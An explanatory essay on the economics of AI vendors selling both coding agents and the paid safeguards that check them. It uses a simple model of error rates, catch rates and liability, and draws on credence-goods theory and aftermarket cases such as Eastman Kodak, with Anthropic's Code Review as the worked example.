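# Who pays when AI vendors sell both the agent and the safeguard that checks it

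## The products, the parties and the cost of an error

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as writing code or changing records. Several companies that sell agents to businesses also sell products that catch the agents' errors. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software, and charges separately for Code Review, which looks for bugs in software changes. Microsoft sells agents for office work and a system for supervising them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a coding agent named Kiro and filters for the text that goes into and comes out of AI models. Each of these companies can earn money from an agent's work and again from checking that work. Whether that weakens its incentive to build a reliable agent depends a good deal on who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

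### One faulty line of code

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the post that announced the product in March 2026, describes an engineer's one-line change to a service already in use. The change looked routine, and a colleague would normally have approved it after a glance. Code Review marked it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step in which a service confirms who is logging in. The engineer fixed the line before it went live and said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

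Anthropic does not say whether a person or an agent wrote the line. Suppose a coding agent wrote it for an online shop that pays for the agent but chose not to pay for the reviewer. The shop's staff approve the change, it goes live, and shoppers can no longer log in.

Four parties are involved in this failure. The model developer trained the AI model behind the agent, and the vendor sold the agent to the shop. Anthropic is both developer and vendor when it sells Claude Code, but the roles can be separate. AWS sells models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and others through Bedrock, a service for renting AI models, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* gives their prices. The shop is the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work and answers to its own customers, the shoppers, for the result. The shoppers have no dealings with the vendor and may not know that an agent wrote any of the shop's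 code.

The shop pays the vendor for the work that produced the faulty line. When the login page fails, shoppers lose time and the shop loses sales. The shop's engineers have to find and repair the fault, quite possibly with the same agent, and the vendor may charge for that work too. The shop also pays any compensation it gives its customers. The vendor pays nothing unless it gives a refund, or a contract or liability law makes it cover part of the cost. The review that would have caught the fault costs $15 to $25 on average, and that money would also have gone to the vendor.

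Agents do cause failures of this kind, though it is hard to tell how often. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), describes a case in which a language model changed a "break" to a "continue" while moving a block of code from one file to another. The change turned an error-logging statement into an infinite loop, which crashed the system. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, told Fortune (2026) about AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review but would have crashed a production database.

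Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81 percent of them said their organization had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. These findings call for some caution because Undo, CodeRabbit and Anthropic all sell remedies for the problem they describe. The 81 percent figure also doesn't show how often an agent errs on a given task, since a company that puts thousands of changes into production in half a year needs only one bad change to be counted.

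### Where the money for safety can go

To prevent the shop's outage, somebody could have spent money on training the model, on protections that the vendor switches on by default, or on an add-on sold separately to existing customers.

Training determines base-model safety, which is how rarely the model errs or causes harm before anyone adds a separate safeguard. The model developer pays for it, and every vendor and deployer that uses the model benefits. A deployer cannot order more of it and can only choose a different model. Price is a poor guide to that choice because a more expensive model is priced for its general ability, and avoiding costly errors is only one part of that ability.

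Some protections come with the agent at no separate price. After an outage of AWS's cost-management tools in one of its two regions in mainland China, an AWS spokesperson told The Decoder (2026) that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it takes any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. Handling these requests takes the deployer time, because a person has to read each one and decide on it. Amazon said the involvement of AI tools in the outage was a coincidence. After the outage, AWS also made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon was using the AI tools in its own business, so its own staff had to spend the extra hours on review.

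Add-ons are safeguards with a price tag. They fall into three groups, which act at different moments and catch different things.

Reviewers of finished work check what the agent has produced before anyone uses it. One of them, Anthropic's Code Review, reads each pull request (a proposed code change awaiting approval) and comments on the lines where it finds a bug. Anthropic charges for it by the token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure usage. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, and the price rises with the size and complexity of the change.

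Filters check the text that goes into and out of a model while it is in use. AWS sells one called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS says customers can combine content filters with lists of denied topics, forbidden words and sensitive information. It charges per 1,000 text units, each a block of up to 1,000 characters, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) set the price of content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 units. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* adds that the filters also work with models from outside Bedrock, including OpenAI's and Google's, so a deployer can buy this kind of check from a company that did not build the model. A filter would probably not have helped the shop, because a broken login line contains no forbidden words or personal data.

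Systems that register and monitor agents track which agents a company is running, what they do and what they can access. Microsoft's Agent 365, for example, combines an inventory of agents with controls on their access to data and applications. Microsoft licenses it per user and recommends a license for everyone who interacts with, owns, manages or sponsors an agent under Agent 365's control. Microsoft also includes it in a larger bundle, Microsoft 365 E7. At the shop, such a system might have blocked the agent's access to the login service or shown the engineers afterwards what the agent had done, but it is not designed to detect errors in code.

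The market for these tools is young, and prices are often hard to find. Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) lists 83 tools, 37 of which are open source or have an open-source edition. Of the 62 that are not purely open source, the directory records no public price for 38. Larger companies are buying the makers of such tools: 23 of the 83 listings record an acquisition, and 14 of those records date from 2026. The directory has no category for code review, so it understates the range of add-ons.

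The line between a default protection and an add-on is not sharp either. In *Five Questions to Answer Before Buying an AI Security Product*, Zeltser (2026) advises buyers to ask whether a safeguard is a product in its own right or a setting in a larger platform, and whether their company already has a license for it. Zeltser, who helps maintain a catalog of products that defend AI systems, also reports that established vendors add AI-specific features to products their customers already own. A vendor can therefore change who pays for a safeguard, without changing how it works, by including it by default or selling it as an add-on.

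### Three ways of charging

A vendor that charges by token bills for the text the model reads and writes. A token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long coding tasks, at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written.

With per-seat pricing, a vendor charges a flat price for each person with access, usually per month and up to some limit on use. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists the Pro plan, which includes Claude Code, at $20 a month.

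A vendor that charges by outcome collects a fee only when the agent completes a task successfully, for instance when a support agent settles a customer's complaint without human help. The vendor and the buyer have to agree on what counts as success and what happens to the fee if someone finds an error a month later.

The choice of pricing affects who pays to repair an error. If the shop pays by token and asks the agent to fix the login page, the vendor charges it again. If the shop pays by seat, the repair uses part of the shop's allowance and some of the vendor's computing power, but the vendor earns nothing more unless the shop exceeds its limit. If the shop pays by outcome, the vendor pays for the repair, as long as the error is found before the shop accepts the work.

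A vendor can bill for the agent and the safeguard in different ways. Anthropic's subscription plans include a usage allowance, but according to its documentation, *Code Review*, reviews do not draw on that allowance and Anthropic bills for them separately. Anthropic's pricing page gives the example of a one-hour coding session on an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, in which the agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The session costs about 70 cents, including a small charge for running time, while a single review at the average price costs more than twenty times as much. The session is a light one, and a long task on a large body of code would cost far more, but the comparison shows that checking can be more than a minor part of the bill.

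### Four quantities

Four quantities are enough to work out who pays. The error rate, *e*, is the share of tasks on which the agent makes a costly error. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of those errors that the safeguard stops. The loss per error, *L*, is the total monetary cost of an uncaught error to everyone who bears part of it. The vendor's share of the loss, *s*, is the fraction of *L* that the vendor pays through law, contract or refund.

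This example uses made-up round numbers: an error rate *e* of 2 percent, a catch rate *d* of 60 percent and a loss *L* of $1,000 per error. Over 1,000 tasks, the agent makes 20 errors, which cost $20,000 without a safeguard. A safeguard stops 12 of them, and the other 8 cost $8,000. The expected loss per task falls from *eL*, or $20, to *e*(1 − *d*)*L*, or $8, so the safeguard saves *edL*, or $12 per task.

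The vendor pays *s* times $8 of the remaining loss per task. If *s* is zero, the deployer and its customers pay all of it. If *s* is 10 percent, the vendor pays 80 cents and the others pay $7.20.

None of the four is a fixed property of a product. The catch rate depends on the model inside the safeguard and on what people do with its findings. Code Review never blocks a change by itself, so an error counts as caught only if somebody reads the comment and acts on it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in Claude Code that made the agent forgetful for some users. The bug got past several human and automated reviews and a series of tests, and the company does not identify its author. When Anthropic later ran Code Review on the changes responsible, the version built on its Opus 4.7 model found the bug and the version built on Opus 4.6 did not.

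The same episode is a small example of a vendor taking on part of a loss. Anthropic believes the bug also made subscribers use up their allowances faster than they expected, and the company reset all subscribers' usage limits. The fault was in Anthropic's own product, not in work an agent had done for a deployer, but a refund in kind like this would raise *s* in either case.

The loss per error varies most. A mislabeled button costs next to nothing, while a failed login page at a busy shop could cost far more than $1,000 within an hour. The figure should also include engineers' time. The leaders in Undo's survey estimated that their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, although some of that debugging would be needed whoever wrote the code.

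With these numbers, a deployer that bears the whole loss should pay at most $12 a task for the safeguard. If each task means one review, Code Review at $15 to $25 would not be worth buying. It would start to be worth buying if the loss per error were $2,000, or if the loss stayed at $1,000 and the error rate were 4 percent, since either change would raise the saving to $24 a task. If the error rate fell to 1 percent, the saving would be only $6, and many deployers would have no reason to buy the safeguard. When the company selling the safeguard could also lower the error rate, there are obvious grounds to suspect that it has less reason to prevent errors because it earns money by catching them.

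## When does a vendor gain from its own agent's errors?

The suspicion that a company can profit from faults in its own product predates AI agents. When Microsoft released a security suite for Windows in 2006, Techdirt's *Should We Welcome Microsoft's 'Predatory' Pricing?* noted that some people saw the company as trying to profit from vulnerabilities in its own software. One reader commented that an insurance agent who is also your doctor has a major conflict of interest.

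Applied to AI agents, the argument has four premises: the vendor charges separately for the safeguard; the safeguard is worth more to a deployer when the agent errs more often; deployers cannot see the error rate when they choose an agent; and the vendor pays little of the loss when an error gets through. If all four hold, a vendor that makes its agent more reliable will sell less of the safeguard, get no better price for the agent and save almost nothing in compensation.

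A developer always has more possible improvements than it has the staff and computing power to make, so a vendor that gains from its agent's errors would give reliability work lower priority. The argument holds even if the vendor doesn't plant bugs.

The first two premises are easy to accept for a product like Anthropic's Code Review, though a vendor that bundled the safeguard with the agent would have no separate revenue to lose. What buyers know and who pays for the loss vary much more across markets, and a small model helps show how much depends on each.

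The model is an original illustration with the same made-up numbers as before: an error rate of 2 percent, a catch rate of 60 percent, a loss of $1,000 per error and, initially, no vendor liability. The deployer values a task done without error at *V*. One vendor sells both products and charges as much as the deployer will pay. The deployer bears any loss the vendor does not. The vendor's costs stay the same, so they don't affect the comparison. Each case compares the vendor's profit before and after it halves the error rate to 1 percent.

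### Case A: buyers know the error rate

Suppose deployers know the error rate before they buy. Without a safeguard, a deployer expects to lose *eL*, or $20, on each task, so it will pay at most *V* − $20 for the agent. It will pay another *edL*, or $12, for the safeguard. The vendor receives *V* − *e*(1 − *d*)*L* in all, which is *V* − $8.

If the vendor halves the error rate, the deployer will pay $10 more a task for the agent and $6 less for the safeguard, so the vendor gains $4 a task. The loss from uncaught errors also falls by $4, from $8 to $4. The vendor therefore receives the whole benefit of the improvement and should be willing to spend up to $4 a task on it.

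Making the vendor pay part of the loss does not change what it earns here. With a 10 percent share, the vendor would pay 80 cents a task in compensation. The deployer, which now expects to lose less, would pay *V* − $18 for the agent and $10.80 for the safeguard, so the vendor would again end up with *V* − $8. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar result for model providers, who pass the cost of liability on in their fees. An article from the Cato Institute states the general result that if consumers are fully informed of the risks, a well-functioning market delivers an efficient level of safety even without product liability law.

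The same reasoning applies to printers and ink. Hattori and Glazer (2013) point out in *How to Commit to a Future Price* that the more a seller charges for the supplies, the less a buyer will pay for the machine. The seller does best by pricing the supplies at what one more unit costs to make and taking its profit on the machine.

Even when buyers know everything, the vendor doesn't have the full incentive to reduce errors, because a deployer cares about the losses it bears itself and some losses fall on its customers. If $300 of the $1,000 loss falls on shoppers who never get it back, the deployer will pay for protection against only $700. Halving the error rate then earns the vendor $2.80 a task instead of $4.

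### Case B: buyers find out too late

Suppose a deployer learns the agent's error rate only after it has built its work around the agent. It chose the agent based on a guess about reliability, and the price it pays reflects that guess, not the true rate. Once it sees the errors, it decides whether to buy the safeguard.

If the vendor isn't liable for errors, halving the error rate cuts the safeguard's value from $12 to $6 and doesn't change the agent's price. The vendor loses $6 a task, even if the improvement costs nothing.

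If the vendor pays a share *s* of each uncaught loss, the deployer will pay only *ed*(1 − *s*)*L* for the safeguard, because it no longer needs protection against the vendor's part of the loss. The vendor also pays *se*(1 − *d*)*L* in compensation for uncaught errors. Subtracting this from the safeguard revenue leaves *eL*(*d* − *s*), so the vendor's profit rises with the error rate *e* whenever the catch rate *d* is higher than the vendor's share *s* of the loss.

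| Vendor's share of the loss | Safeguard revenue per task | Compensation per task | Change in profit if the error rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12.00 | $0 | −$6 |
| 10% | $10.80 | $0.80 | −$5 |
| 60% | $4.80 | $4.80 | $0 |
| 100% | $0 | $8.00 | +$4 |

The break-even share of 60 percent is high, and a better safeguard raises it. If the safeguard caught 90 percent of errors, the vendor would gain from a more reliable agent only if it bore more than 90 percent of the loss.

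A vendor that bears the whole loss gains $4, as in Case A. This agrees with an older result about defective products. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson (1983) assume that consumers underestimate their losses and find that strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm whether or not it was careless, still leads to the best accident rate. But when producers have market power, strict liability leaves the industry making too little of the product, and if that power is large enough, a negligence rule works better. This qualification may matter for AI.

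The threshold also quantifies a familiar observation about computer security. In the textbook chapter *Economics*, Anderson says many security failures happen because the people who guard a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. In Case B, the vendor guards the system, but the deployer suffers when it fails.

The vendor still has a good reason to improve the safeguard. Raising the catch rate by ten percentage points earns it $2 a task in both Case A and Case B. So if buyers learn about errors too late, the vendor would probably shift its safety budget from training the model toward the product that checks it. Deployers would see safety improve, but they would have to pay separately for the improvements.

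Running costs reduce what a vendor gains from its agent's errors. If the safeguard sold for $12 a task at the 2 percent error rate and cost $8 to run, the vendor would make $4 a task. At a 1 percent error rate, the safeguard would be worth only $6 to the deployer, so the vendor would stop selling it. The vendor would then lose $4 a task from the lower error rate, rather than the $6 it would lose if the safeguard cost nothing to run. Vendors also tend to post one price, so errors affect the number of buyers more than the price. At a fixed $12 a task and a 2 percent error rate, the safeguard is worth buying for deployers who lose at least $1,000 per error. If the error rate halves, only those who lose at least $2,000 will buy it.

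A careful deployer could test several agents before choosing one, which would bring its situation closer to Case A. But the vendor can later change the model behind the agent, so the test results may no longer hold. *From Planned to Dynamic Obsolescence* (Arbuzov, Kerman and Tenev, 2025) models a monopolist that can shorten a product's life after the sale, for instance through a software update. The monopolist does so when it can, but it would earn more if it could commit in advance to leaving the product alone, because buyers expect the downgrade and pay less. A vendor might therefore gain from a binding promise about reliability, provided that its buyers also anticipate such changes.

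### Why competitors may not expose the problem

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why a rival with a better agent may not tell buyers what they are missing, even though it would seem to gain by doing so. The paper studies hidden prices for extras and the model above has hidden errors, but the two problems have a similar structure.

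Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs the hotel $100 to supply. Guests who do not think ahead spend another $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which for simplicity are assumed to cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the price of the room down to $80. A second hotel could charge $100, include the extras and warn everyone about the first hotel's charges. But a guest who heeds the warning can still book the $80 room, bring a cell phone and take a taxi. If the inconvenience is equivalent to $10, the guest's total cost is $90, so the second hotel's warning has helped its rival's customers get a better deal than its own $100 room. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

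In the formal model, firms can keep hiding the price of extras if the share of unaware customers is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the highest price a firm can charge for them. For the hotel, that is $10 divided by $20, so more than half the guests would have to be unaware.

The example also applies to agents. Suppose competition forces a vendor to give back its $12 of safeguard revenue per task as a discount on the agent, and the safeguard costs nothing to run. Its customers get the agent for $12 below cost, pay $12 for the safeguard and lose $8 to the errors it misses, so their total is $8 above the agent's cost. A rival halves its error rate, sells its agent at cost and gives its safeguard away, so its customers' total is only $4 above cost. But once the rival has advertised all this, an informed deployer can keep the discounted agent and buy an equally good reviewer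 from an independent company for, say, $5. Its total is then just $1 above cost, so the rival gains nothing by advertising.

This can't last if everyone does it, because the discount depends on customers who still buy the vendor's own safeguard. With these numbers, informed deployers begin to prefer the rival when fewer than three quarters of the vendor's customers buy its safeguard. Gabaix and Laibson likewise expect hidden charges to fall as customers learn about them, and cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer fees the longer they have held an account. New customers and new hidden charges can keep the practice going. Each new agent model could do the same, since what a deployer learned about the old one may not apply.

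### Errors that the buyer never sees

Case B assumes that the deployer eventually learns how often the agent errs. That makes the agent what economists call an experience good, whose quality becomes clear in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives wine as an example. But some of an agent's errors stay hidden in use. A subtle security flaw may sit in a shop's code for years, and a deployer with no engineers of its own has little hope of finding it.

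Credence goods are goods and services, such as car repairs and medical treatment, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways the seller can take advantage of this. The seller can do too little, do more than the problem requires, or do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one. The paper cites a Swiss study in which an average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations, and a survey for the US Department of Transportation which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Neither figure measures how often AI vendors would behave this way, but both come from trades in which the same person diagnoses the problem and sells the treatment or repair.

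A vendor that sells both an agent and its safeguard is much like the mechanic, since the safeguard's reports may be the deployer's main evidence of how often the agent fails. A deployer that never learns the true error rate will pay for the safeguard based on the rate it believes. If it believes the rate is 2 percent when it is 1 percent, it will pay $12 for a saving of $6. The vendor then profits from the deployer's fear of errors. Actual errors earn the vendor nothing extra, but it has no commercial reason to prevent them unless it bears some of the loss.

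Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that the market can keep experts honest under three conditions. The customers must be alike. Getting the diagnosis and the repair from one seller must be much cheaper than shopping around, so that both sides are in effect committed after the diagnosis. Finally, either the customer must be able to verify what the seller did, or a liability rule must protect the customer from a repair that is too cheap to work.

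Even the simplest item on an AI bill, the token count, is hard to verify. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that a provider could report four tokens for the word "Damascus" when its model had used two, and the user would have no way to check. The paper proposes charging by the character instead, because users can count characters themselves.

Liability helps prevent shoddy work but does less to prevent overcharging. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), Erlei simulated a market in which language models played both the experts and their customers. Under a rule that obliged experts to solve the customer's problem, every customer went to an expert. The experts still overcharged, except those that Erlei had set up to dislike unequal outcomes. This fits the theory that a seller that has to fix a problem can still exaggerate it, though language models playing customers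 may well be more trusting than a purchasing department.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention another remedy, separating doctors from pharmacies so that whoever prescribes a drug earns nothing from selling it. The equivalent for a deployer is to buy the agent and the safeguard from different companies.

### Case C: rival safeguards

If an independent company sells an equally good safeguard for $5 a task, which is what it costs to run, the vendor can no longer charge more than $5. The vendor's safeguard is worth $12 to the deployer at an error rate of 2 percent and $6 at 1 percent, but the price is $5 either way, so the vendor no longer loses safeguard revenue by halving the error rate.

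When rival safeguards are available, the vendor has no reason to want its agent to make errors, but it still gains little from preventing them if buyers cannot see the error rate when they choose an agent. Its only gain is that it pays less compensation. If the vendor is liable for 10 percent of the loss, halving the error rate prevents $4 of losses per task but saves the vendor only 40 cents. With no liability, it saves nothing.

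They also give the vendor a motive to keep rivals out. In the best-known case, *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), 18 independent repair companies accused Kodak of using its control of spare parts to take over the repair of its photocopiers. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Kodak did 80 to 95 percent of the servicing of its own equipment, and the independents charged substantially less. In 1985 and 1986 Kodak began to sell parts only to owners who used its service or repaired their own machines. Many of the independents went out of business.

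Kodak's defense was essentially Case A. It argued that it faced competition in the sale of machines, so if it overcharged for repairs, buyers would choose another brand. Kodak wanted the courts to accept this as a rule, without a trial, but the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that to compare brands properly, a buyer would have to estimate how often a machine would break down and what the repairs and downtime would cost, and much of this is difficult or impossible to find out in advance. An owner who discovers the true cost later may stay with the brand because switching is expensive. Ordinary buyers also couldn't count on well-informed ones to keep prices down, since a seller can offer the well-informed better terms. A deployer choosing an agent has to make the same kind of estimate, with the error rate in place of the breakdown rate.

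The ruling was narrow because the Court had to take the independents' evidence as true at that stage, and it acknowledged that Kodak's arguments might still prove correct. Kodak lost the trial that followed, but *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (2012) found that defendants had won almost all the later cases of this kind. Deployers therefore can't count on antitrust law to keep the market for safeguards open.

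Economists disagreed about the case. Borenstein, MacKie-Mason and Netz (1993), in *The Economics of Customer Lock-In and Market Power in Services*, argue that Kodak's defense fails even if buyers are fully informed and foresee every change in costs and technology. In their model, competition among manufacturers drives total profit to zero by lowering machine prices, while repairs stay expensive. This explains why some of the firms accused of exploiting their customers were in poor financial health, including Wang Laboratories, which was in bankruptcy proceedings. An AI vendor could likewise lose money overall and still gain from its agent's errors.

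However, *When Does Aftermarket Monopolization Soften Foremarket Competition?* reports that Shapiro and Teece thought a manufacturer that cared about its reputation would be unlikely to exploit its existing customers. Carlton and Waldman, in *Competition, Monopoly, and Aftermarkets*, show that practices which hurt competition in repairs can be efficient, and advise courts to pause before intervening. The efficiency argument may apply to AI, since a vendor that knows how its agent works might build a safeguard that catches more errors than an outsider's could. But Keeler (2024), in *Tractor Troubles*, finds reasonable market conditions in which two manufacturers both have an incentive to restrict repairs even when they compete.

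### What could hold a vendor back

The model treats each task as a single sale, but most vendors want repeat customers. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models sellers that choose, in each period, how good an AI model to use and how much effort to put into checking its work. The threat of losing future profits makes the effort worthwhile. I expect this threat to work best for errors the deployer notices within minutes, like the shop's broken login page, and worst for the hidden flaws that make an agent a credence good. Borenstein and colleagues also found that concern for reputation lowered repair prices, but not all the way to cost.

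Competition between agents helps if it gives buyers better information. A deployer that rents models through a service such as Bedrock can try several on its own work and can probably switch more easily than the owner of a Kodak copier could. If vendors compete only on price, they will return their safeguard profits to buyers as discounts and still have no reason to reduce errors.

A reliable vendor could also show its confidence by agreeing to pay more of the loss. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites research going back to the 1980s on how warranties signal quality that buyers cannot see. The signal works because the promise costs an unreliable seller more. In the model, a promise to pay 60 percent of uncaught losses costs the vendor $4.80 a task at an error rate of 2 percent and $2.40 at 1 percent. The promise depends on the vendor's ability to pay, which a small startup may lack.

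Charging by outcome looks like such a promise, and it improves on the alternatives. According to *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), charging by token can reward a wordy agent, and a subscription can tempt the provider to save money by lowering quality. The paper adds that if a few large providers dominate, only customers with enough market power to set their own terms will be able to negotiate payment by outcome. Even those customers may get less protection than they expect. If a failed task causes a $1,000 loss, a vendor that gives up its $5 fee bears half a percent of that loss, far below the break-even share of 60 percent in Case B.

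Perhaps the best reason to doubt that a vendor gains from its own agent's errors is that safeguards help to sell agents. Suppose a task is worth $15 to the deployer, but the expected loss from the agent's errors is $20. No sensible deployer would give the agent that task, even if the agent were free. If a safeguard cuts the expected loss to $8, the deployer would pay up to $7 for the agent and safeguard together. Halving the agent's error rate as well would cut the loss to $4 and raise that limit to $11. A vendor that wants its agent used for more tasks therefore has reason to want both the safeguard and fewer errors.

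The more a vendor earns from the agent, the less extra work it needs to make up for lost safeguard revenue. Suppose it makes $10 a task on the agent and $12 on the safeguard, as in Case B with no liability. Halving the error rate cuts its profit per task from $22 to $16, so it needs about 38 percent more tasks to earn as much as before. If it makes $50 on the agent, it needs only about 11 percent more. The vendor is most tempted to leave errors unfixed when the agent is cheap and the safeguard is expensive, as when a paid review follows a light coding session.

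## Paid code review from the maker of the coding agent

Anthropic launched Code Review on March 9, 2026, as a research preview for companies on its Team and Enterprise plans. It runs on Claude, the same family of AI models that writes code in Claude Code, but it also reviews code that people or other vendors' agents wrote.

### How a review works

Depending on the company's settings, a review starts when a developer opens a pull request, after every later push (an upload of further changes to it), or only when someone asks for it. Several agents then read the change in parallel. Anthropic says each looks for a different class of problem, such as logic errors, security vulnerabilities or broken edge cases, and that they also read the surrounding code. A verification step checks each suspected bug against the code's actual behavior to filter out false alarms. Code Review then removes duplicates,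 ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them.

Each finding gets one of three labels: "Important" for a bug worth fixing before the change goes in, "Nit" for a minor point, and "Pre-existing" for a bug that was already there. Pre-existing bugs can be serious. Anthropic says that when TrueNAS reworked some encryption code in its open-source software, Code Review found an older bug in nearby code that was silently wiping stored encryption keys on every sync.

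Catches like this make the safeguard's revenue less dependent on the agent's errors. If half of the bugs in a company's code come from people or from other vendors' agents, halving the error rate of Anthropic's agent removes only a quarter of the bugs. The dependence grows as the agent writes a larger share of the code.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic reported that the share of its pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16 percent before it used Code Review on its own code to 54 percent by the launch. Code Review found issues in 84 percent of changes of more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 per change, and in 31 percent of changes of under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect.

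That last figure suggests a very low rate of false alarms, but it depends on how Anthropic counted them. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that a finding was "marked incorrect" if an engineer resolved the comment without fixing anything. Engineers in a hurry may ignore a bad comment, as VentureBeat pointed out, and Anthropic would not have counted it.

The figures also don't show what share of costly bugs Code Review catches. To calculate that, Anthropic would need to know how many the tool missed. At launch, Anthropic had not published a test against known bugs or a comparison with competitors, and the spokesperson gave VentureBeat no figures for bugs caught per dollar.

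Results from the team that builds Claude Code come closer to what a buyer wants to know. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code's code. From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. That drop can't be attributed to Code Review alone, because the team also runs automated tests, a separate security review and gradual releases, and uses a classifier to decide how many people must approve each change. With more merges, a smaller share may not mean fewer reverts. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40 percent, the team would have reverted a fifth more changes than before.

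Anthropic bears much of the loss when its own code fails, and it runs Code Review on nearly every change. This is decent evidence that a review is worth what it costs to run, but weaker evidence that it is worth $20 to a deployer, since Anthropic doesn't pay the list price.

### The bill for a hundred developers

Suppose a company has 100 developers who each open one pull request every working day. At $20 per review, the 2,000 reviews over 20 working days would cost $40,000.

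At the average costs Anthropic gives for Claude Code, the company pays between one and a half and almost three times as much for checking code as for writing it. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average at about $13 per developer per active day, or $26,000 a month for the whole company if everyone uses it every working day. The same page gives a lower monthly average of $150 to $250 per developer, or $15,000 to $25,000 for the company, presumably because not everyone uses it every day.

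Both prices may change. Rojas (2026) reports in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* that Anthropic's estimate for writing code was $6 a day some months earlier and rose as sessions grew longer and more automated. In late October, Anthropic's documentation still listed an average of $15 to $25 a review. Anthropic has since introduced Quick, Standard and Deep levels of review, so the cost probably now depends on which one a company picks.

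One change per developer per day may also be too low for companies that rely heavily on agents. Wang reports that changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. At $20 each, reviewing 30,000 changes would cost $600,000 a day.

A company can limit the bill with a monthly cap. Once spending reaches the cap, Code Review skips further reviews and posts a comment about the skipped review, according to Anthropic. If the company in this example set its cap at $20,000, it would get no reviews in the second half of the month unless it raised the cap.

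### Code Review as insurance

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the price to VentureBeat, saying that "the cost of a shipped bug dwarfs $20/review" and calling Code Review "an insurance product for code quality". Many bugs do cost far more than $20, but a company pays for a review of every change, and most changes contain no costly bug.

The spokesperson also said that a single production incident can cost more in engineers' time than a month of Code Review. That is easy to believe for one developer, whose 20 reviews a month cost $400, or four hours of work at an assumed $100 an hour. For the company with 100 developers, the incident would have to take more than 400 hours of engineers' time.

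The comparison with insurance is also misleading because an insurer pays out when a loss occurs. Code Review makes a loss less likely, but the customer still bears any loss from bugs it misses. The vendor doesn't promise to pay for missed bugs in either the launch post or the product documentation. Any compensation would depend on the contract, and contracts usually limit what a vendor owes.

If Anthropic did insure its reviews, it would have more reason to prevent errors, because it would pay for the ones it missed. With the numbers used earlier (an error rate of 2 percent, a catch rate of 60 percent and a loss of $1,000 per error), uncaught errors would cost it an average of $8 per change, out of its $20 fee. Halving the agent's error rate or raising the catch rate to 80 percent would save it $4 of that.

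Vendors have sensible reasons not to offer this kind of cover. A fully insured customer would have less incentive to test its own code, and the two sides would argue about which losses a review should have prevented.

### What an error earns under metered and flat billing

Anthropic's Enterprise plan costs $20 per seat per month, plus all usage at Anthropic's standard token rates. An Enterprise customer that buys Code Review therefore pays by usage for both the agent and the safeguard. One faulty change can lead to four charges: for writing it, reviewing it, repairing it and, if reviews run after every push, reviewing the repair.

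On the flat-fee Pro, Max and Ultra plans, retries within the usage limit use Anthropic's computing power without bringing in more revenue, so Anthropic has a reason to want the agent to succeed the first time.

But a flat fee also rewards a vendor for using less computing power on each task, which can make errors more likely. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude Code's model thinks before it acts. Anthropic says it did this because long delays made the program look frozen, and that in its tests the lower setting greatly reduced waiting but made the model slightly less intelligent. The change also made customers' usage allowances last longer. Users complained that the agent felt less intelligent, and after about five weeks Anthropic reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

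The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, and nothing in its account suggests that it was trying to save money. But it did change the agent's quality after customers had built their work around it, as Case B allows. The episode is also an example of reputation restraining a vendor, since complaints were enough to make the company restore the old setting.

A vendor can also change which usage it meters. Anthropic announced changes for subscribers who run Claude through its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building automated agents. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, it paused those changes in June 2026, and this usage still counts toward ordinary subscription limits.

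Under metered billing, errors in the code have only a small direct effect on the deployer's review bill. The price depends on the size of the change and the complexity of the codebase, so a large, clean change costs more to review than a small, faulty one. The documentation also lists the number of issues that need verification as a factor, so a change that looks suspicious costs more to review even if the suspicions turn out to be wrong.

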